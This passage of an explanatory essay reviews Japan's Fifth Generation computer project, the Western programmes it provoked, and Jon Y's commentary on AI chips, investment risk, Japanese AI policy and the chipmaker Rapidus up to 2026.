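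However, 150 million LIPS was a peak speed on simple operations. The speed users got depended on how well a program could be divided among processors. ICOT's theorem prover divided well, and it settled some open questions in algebra. Other demonstrations included legal reasoning, comparing protein sequences and laying out circuits on chips. With the best Prolog compilers of the early 1990s, ordinary workstations ran at more than a million LIPS. A buyer could get more speed from one mass-produced processor than from one of ICOT's, though the comparison is a little unfair to the PIM because KL1 also had to keep track of which steps were waiting.

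### The alarm in the West

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983. They predicted that systems built from specialists' knowledge would dominate computing by the 1990s, and warned that the United States would fall behind without an organised effort of its own. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project well, but he had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems and would benefit if the government took the warning seriously.

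McCarthy agreed that such systems would become more important, but disliked the "apocalyptic language" about a fight that only one country's computer industry could survive. He thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. He was much more doubtful that intelligent processing of knowledge could become the centre of computing within ten years, because that needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He also doubted that engineers on three-year loans were the right people for that problem.

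This was a good forecast. ICOT built the machines and reached its speed target but never came close to general intelligence. In the review, McCarthy also argued that the Moon landings were a poor model for funding research, because their planners could foresee every step and cut whatever was not in the plan. McCarthy wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money. Academics like McCarthy already worked this way, so McCarthy too had a stake in the advice.

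Governments and companies preferred large programmes. American firms formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, planning to spend about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system, as well as the chips and software to run them. The *New York Times* traced both MCC and, in part, the Pentagon programme to the Japanese challenge.

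Britain sent a delegation to the 1981 conference. Its Alvey programme began in 1983 with a budget of about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. The programme was named after the British Telecom engineer who chaired the planning committee. Some of the money went to AI research under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a decade after the Lighthill report had helped make such research hard to fund in Britain.

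KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* argues that Western fear was larger than the project, and the budgets support this. Strategic Computing and Alvey each planned to spend more than ICOT did, although both also covered work outside AI. Strategic Computing's planned budget alone was more than twice the $400 million that the *New York Times* reported for Japan, which counts against the claim on another website, *The History of AI in Japan*, that the Fifth Generation was the most expensive national gamble in AI's history.

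The fear extended to Japanese supercomputers, the subject of Jon Y's *Japanese Peril Created the Internet*. Asianometry's episode description gives them part of the credit for turning ARPANET, a military research network, into the Internet. Jon Y's claim does not cover ICOT.

Strategic Computing soon ran into trouble. In 1985 its test vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at less than walking pace. This was progress, but the vehicle was still far from able to cross a battlefield. According to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office, oversaw the shift of money away from AI in the late 1980s. An O'Reilly timeline dates the cancellation of the initiative's new AI spending to 1988. But DARPA kept paying for parallel computers for AI, science and other uses.

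*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the whole episode as a government-funded bubble centred on expert systems. If so, the Fifth Generation mattered at least as much for the spending it provoked abroad as for anything ICOT built. The article also describes the 1970s as a time of steady growth in the research community, not an AI winter, and counts the slump after the 1980s as the first real winter.

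### Failure or basic research?

On 5 June 1992, under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", the *New York Times* reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want its technology. According to the newspaper, the plan had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction, so Japan's willingness to stay the course became a liability. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," it quoted Fuchi as saying. He said they were now criticized for failing to reach such grand goals.

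The companies had good reasons to lose interest. Their customers used IBM-compatible mainframes and, increasingly, Unix workstations, and KL1 programs did not fit either. ICOT's applications were demonstrations that no customer depended on. The newspaper did count it as a benefit that the project had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject this way of judging the project. They argue that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal", and that MITI mainly wanted to fund basic research that would benefit the international community. Companies do less basic research than would be best for society because competitors can use the results too. Nakamura and Shibuya therefore assess the project's effect on academic research, its benefits to other countries and its success in overcoming this problem,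 and conclude that it met its main objective.

The project's early statements contradict the word "never". Moto-oka's committee listed international competition among the social needs that the new computers should meet, along with international cooperation, low productivity in parts of the economy, scarce energy and an ageing population. The target for machine translation also described a useful product. MITI was a trade and industry ministry, and it staffed the project from Japan's computer manufacturers.

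But the claim that the project was basic research predates its results. In 1983 McCarthy described it as an attempt to break the habit of copying and produce Japan's own share of innovations. ICOT had already held open conferences in English, published a journal in English and welcomed foreign visitors. This openness from the start undercuts a contrast in the *New York Times* story, which presented the decision to give the software away, even to foreigners, as a sharp change from the project's beginnings. The fear in America, however, had changed a great deal.

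MITI probably saw no conflict between the two aims. If Japan's companies had relied too much on foreign ideas, original research was a way to make them competitive later. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the Fifth Generation as an effort to overtake the American computer industry, which captures the project's ambition but leaves out its openness. Nakamura and Shibuya describe the openness but leave out the ambition.

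Even as basic research, the project had mixed results. It produced a respected parallel language, working machines and new mathematics, but it made little progress on common sense, which McCarthy considered the important scientific problem. Nakamura and Shibuya also credit it with making the research it started independent of government money. But they date the project's end to March 1995 and published in 1996, so they had at most about a year and a half to see whether that research would last.

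Even if the project had succeeded, it probably would not have given the world AI thirty years earlier, contrary to a suggestion in Tokyo Weekender. ICOT's machines applied rules that people had written, and a faster machine would not have supplied the missing rules. Today's AI systems learn from very large amounts of data, which ICOT's design did not provide for.

The March 1995 date includes two years of follow-on work after the main project closed in 1993. ICOT's researchers used that time to make their software independent of the PIM. They wrote a compiler called KLIC, which translated KL1 into C, the standard language of Unix, so that KL1 programs could run on ordinary computers.

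## What Jon Y concludes about bets on AI today, 2023 to 2026

Jon Y's comments on present-day AI focus on its hardware and the people who pay for it. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, he told Hear This Idea that he spent no time on artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can), which he called "a moving goalpost". He said the chip industry would "move heaven and earth" for the next 10 to 20 years if the money was there, but that the money could vanish at any second.

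### Memory, software and customers

Jon Y thought memory was the main limit on AI chips. Google's TPU, a chip specialised for neural networks, mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, but it first has to fetch the numbers, usually from separate memory chips. His interviewers recalled from one of his videos that fetching data from outside the chip takes about 200 times as much energy as the calculation.

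Fetching also takes time. Suppose a language model has 20 billion weights of two bytes each, and the chip can read 4 trillion bytes and do 1,000 trillion operations per second. These are round figures, close to those of a top AI chip in 2023. To produce the next word for one user, the chip does two things:

- It reads every weight once: 40 billion bytes, which takes 10 milliseconds.
- It does one multiplication and one addition per weight: 40 billion operations, which take 0.04 milliseconds.

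The calculating circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving 250 users together would keep the circuits busy, because the weights need to be read only once for the whole group. This works only if that many requests arrive at once. Jon Y dreamed of a chip large enough to hold the entire model, but doubted it would be economical.

Jon Y attributed Nvidia's lead more to software than to better hardware. Graphics chips (GPUs) suit neural networks because they have thousands of small processors that work on parts of a task at the same time. Programmers wrote their AI software on top of CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general programs on its GPUs. He compared CUDA to Windows, whose advantage comes from how many people already use it.

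Jon Y thought the main obstacle for a challenger was finding a use that the big companies could not serve and that would cover the fixed costs. He thought manufacturing was less of a problem, because a start-up that raised $200 million could design a chip and have TSMC make it with the same process as Nvidia's A100. For a chip that only ran models that were already trained, he asked whether there was a use "worth giving TSMC a billion dollars".

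Jon Y's example of a difficult challenge was silicon photonics, in which chips send signals as light and could lose much less energy. Silicon doesn't emit light, so engineers have to add other materials to it or bring the light in from outside. Both add cost, while TSMC keeps improving ordinary chips.

### Nvidia and the Lisp machine

Lisp machines lost to ordinary computers in much the same way, because chips that sold in larger numbers improved faster. But Nvidia is closer to Sun, the workstation maker, than to Symbolics. Gamers paid for the early development of GPUs, and AI researchers got a mass-produced chip that happened to suit them.

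The volumes are also very different. Newquist estimated that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines worldwide. In October 2024, Jon Y appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel said companies were training models at sites with 100,000 GPUs, and that China alone was still getting more than a million GPUs a year despite American export controls.

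Nvidia also has the outside programmers that Symbolics never attracted. So the Lisp machine is mainly a warning for start-ups with narrowly specialised chips. It supports Jon Y's point that they need a large enough use. Google's TPU is somewhere in between, because it is specialised but Google itself is a huge customer.

However, Nvidia's data-centre chips are no longer gaming cards that also run AI, so gamers could not make up for a sharp fall in AI demand. A new kind of AI model could also hurt Nvidia if it ran badly on GPUs. Dylan Patel thought this was unlikely to happen easily, because researchers favour models that suit the chips they have. Suppose a new model needs 30 per cent less computation but can use only half of a GPU's speed. It would take 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 times as long to run, so nobody would adopt it. This protects Nvidia from small improvements in method, but not from one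 that needs far less computation.

### Revenue and the risk of another bust

The two guests disagreed about whether AI companies were spending too much. When Dylan Patel said revenue didn't matter, Jon Y replied, "Revenue matters." He thought AI had to become another opportunity the size of the smartphone, and Dwarkesh Patel suggested Apple's revenue of roughly $200 billion a year as a benchmark.

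Dylan Patel's argument was mostly about timing. He said revenue arrives a year or two after the spending, so a company with an impressive new model can raise money for the next one before customers have paid. He estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $500 million to train, and said it had already generated billions in recurring revenue. He added that technology executives saw investing too little as a bigger risk than investing too much. He also said that the companies investing were extremely profitable and had not relied on debt, unlike those in the 1990s bubble.

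Jon Y accepted that revenue could lag, but he objected that everything depended on GPT-5, which nobody had seen yet. If it failed to impress people, he said, "this is all void". He compared AI to fibre optics, not Lisp machines. Investors had put immense sums into optical technologies around the 1990s because they expected the fibre boom to continue. The boom ended in 2002 or 2003, and he saw no revival in the following two decades. "You could freeze AI for another two decades," he said, which would be a longer winter than either of the earlier ones.

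GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to mixed reviews, but investment continued. Revenue has since grown enough to mostly answer his doubt about it. Benjamin Todd, in *AI Wasn't Overhyped. Almost Everyone Underestimated It* (October 2026), counted a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. That is half the Apple benchmark, and both companies sell mostly software.

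The $100 billion is also about 500 times Phillips's figure for the 1986 Lisp machine market, or roughly 170 times after inflation. The comparison is rough because the 1986 figure leaves out other AI products and the 2026 figure other AI companies. But the gap in use is even wider, since OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Jon Y's account of demand had changed by January 2025. In 2023 he had noted that Apple still paid for TSMC's newest processes, and said he would raise an eyebrow if an AI company took over that role. In his Stratechery interview he suggested that TSMC might have expected little from its 2-nanometre process and so built a smaller factory for it. Then AI took off, and TSMC was changing its plans as fast as it could. The title of his 2026 video, *Silicon Valley Thinks TSMC is Braking the AI Boom*, refers to a complaint that there are too few chips,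 whereas in 2023 he had worried that there would be too few buyers.

Jon Y doesn't seem pessimistic about the technology itself. The description of his TaiwanPlus interview, *Asianometry’s Jon Breaks Down Taiwan and TSMC’s Semiconductor Journey*, lists both AI hype and "why tech optimism still matters" as topics.

Jerry Kaplan is more pessimistic. He co-founded Teknowledge, which sold expert systems to companies in the 1980s. At an October 2025 event described in the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), he said his company's business model had relied on incorrect assumptions, and he thinks the AI industry's does too. Asked whether this boom was different, he said, "It's different just like last time." He expects the bubble to burst, with dire consequences for all of society. Adam Cheyer, who co-founded the company behind Siri, was more optimistic at the same event.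 He pointed to AI's progress on protein folding and on mathematical problems that had been open for 50 years.

Kaplan's explanation of the 1980s weakens his comparison. He thinks expert systems collapsed because the technology couldn't do what its sellers promised, which is much harder to say of today's models. In *Quantifying the Mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

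But good technology can still be a bad investment. The fibre networks worked too, and their owners went bankrupt because they had built more than customers would pay for. Dylan Patel described companies securing enough data-centre space to spend over $100 billion on chips in 2026 and again in 2027. Revenue of $100 billion is enormous by the standards of the 1980s, but not compared with spending on that scale. Jon Y's fibre parallel is therefore a better guide to what could go wrong now than the Lisp machine. A bust of this kind would ruin investors, but people would probably keep using the models and data centres, as they kept using the Internet after 2002.

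### Custom models and cost-cutting in Japan

Jon Y returned to the subject after visiting Tokyo, in *The Japanese AI Boom Needs A Little More Ambition*. Xevol's summary of the video, dated 12 February 2026, is machine-generated, so it is better evidence of his topics than of his exact wording. According to the summary, he found that consumers and programmers used AI widely, but nearly all the popular tools were foreign. Companies were slower to adopt it, and one large personnel firm was proud of having automated a tax form with a simple online wizard.

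Much of the development work goes to system integrators, which build and maintain software for individual clients. They train small models for single jobs, such as pressing the buttons a power plant operator would press. Jon Y worries that competitors with large language models will "vastly outperform these little AI models". He sees a risk of "Galapagos syndrome", the Japanese term for products that suit the home market so closely that they cannot compete abroad.

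Both 1980s episodes support this concern, since general-purpose products overtook specialised ones. But small models are cheap to run. The 2026 overview *Who controls compute supply chains* describes NTT's tsuzumi 2, a Japanese model that runs on a single GPU and matches much larger models in some business fields. An integrator could also replace a small model with a large one later and keep the client, which was harder for a company that had built its own computers.

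Jon Y also cites the economist Richard Katz's point that Japanese executives expect AI to cut costs, whereas American firms expect it to bring in revenue. The record of the 1980s gives this less support. Some of the most successful expert systems cut costs, including XCON and the American Express fraud system. They were limited because each one solved a single company's problem. A cost-cutting tool that thousands of companies can buy also brings in revenue for its seller.

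### What the government pays for

Japan's government again shares the costs of AI development. MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), runs a programme called GENIAC that helps companies pay for the computing power to train models. Companies compete for the money, which earned it the nickname "AI Squid Game". *Technology M and A 2026* (Roku and Matsuzaki, 2026) puts the programme's allocation to six computing providers at 72.5 billion yen. That is about a third more than the government spent on the whole Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation. But GENIAC supports several companies' models instead of choosing one design for everyone, so it is closer to the competitive funding McCarthy recommended in 1983.

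Jon Y criticizes Japan's government for caring more about "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computers under a country's own control, than about competing worldwide. He grants that sovereign AI makes Japan more resilient but fears that it will cut developers off from the best data and tools.

The argument for resilience has become stronger since his video. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to block foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model, and CSIS's *Japan's Take on AI Sovereignty with Hiroki Habuka* covers how this changed the Japanese government's definition of sovereign AI. A country that relies entirely on the best foreign model can suddenly lose access to it. But a weak domestic model would be a poor backup, so Jon Y's concern about quality still applies.

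Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, is central to these plans. Its Chainer software inspired PyTorch, now a standard tool for building neural networks. According to The Information, a government-funded institute is giving the company access to more than 70 billion pages of Japanese text. IDC (2026) describes a joint programme in which the head of Preferred Networks leads research and the company lends its engineers, much as manufacturers lent theirs to ICOT. IDC considers sovereignty less important than whether the arrangement can produce something usable.

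The company has also designed its own MN-Core chips since 2017, which saves it from paying Nvidia's high prices. After ChatGPT appeared, it turned to a version with stacked layers for running language models, due by 2027. Jon Y praises this as an example of Japan's strength in hardware. By his 2023 standard, though, the chip needs enough customers to cover its fixed costs, and Nvidia's software is as much of an obstacle for a Japanese company as for any other.

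In 2023 he made a more practical suggestion, that governments help with power, water and land. He said TSMC mostly asks Taiwan's government for these, not for tax breaks. Japan could use the same help. About half of its nuclear plants are idle, he says in the 2026 video, and *Who controls compute supply chains* reports waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in inner Tokyo. Of all his advice to governments, this is the easiest to defend, because power is useful whichever chips and models succeed.

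### Rapidus and the question of ambition

Rapidus, a chipmaker founded in 2022, is a much larger bet. Japan had given up on advanced logic chips at about 20 nanometres, and Rapidus is trying to go straight to 2 nanometres. By May 2026 the government had committed 2.35 trillion yen in research support, more than 40 times the cost of the Fifth Generation project. The company plans to start mass production in 2027, at 25,000 wafers a month.

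In 2023 Jon Y expected Rapidus to reach 2 nanometres at least one or two years after its rivals, by which time fewer customers would pay to design chips for that process. He said such catch-up projects often fail because they cannot find customers, even when the engineering is good. In January 2025 he joked that Rapidus would make "fine artisanal wafers". He was confident that it could make ten perfect wafers, but not that it could make 10,000. He also recalled that a Taiwanese government institute had tried to unite small memory-chip makers against Samsung, and he called the attempt a massive failure.

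Jon Y sounds more positive in the 2026 video, where he praises Rapidus for choosing lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML over Japan's Nikon. Lithography prints the circuit pattern on a chip. According to Xevol, he blames loyalty to domestic tools for the decline of Japan's chip industry in the 1980s.

Loyalty to Nikon may have made the decline of Japan's chipmakers worse, but it cannot have started it, because the dates don't fit. Six of the world's ten largest chip companies were still Japanese in 1989, and Jon Y himself told Stratechery that ASML surprised its Japanese rivals with faster machines mainly in the early 2000s. *Who controls compute supply chains* gives more weight to the strong yen, American trade barriers, and Japanese firms' insistence on both designing and making their chips.

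Choosing ASML also doesn't solve the problem he identified in 2023, which is finding customers. The overview reports that this is still considered Rapidus's biggest commercial risk. To win customers, Rapidus's chief executive promises to deliver small batches of custom chips three to four times as fast as any rival. That could attract AI start-ups, but nobody has tried the method on a commercial scale. Stratechery's *Japan* page summarises an article that concludes Rapidus makes no economic sense.

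"The thing that I think Japan most lacks compared to Silicon Valley is ambition," Jon Y says in the video. This is a fair description of companies that use AI to fill in forms, but it doesn't explain the government's record. The Fifth Generation project had plenty of ambition but the wrong technical approach, and Rapidus is ambitious too. Jon Y's older point about customers explains more, including the fate of ICOT's machines, and Rapidus can be judged by it within a few years.
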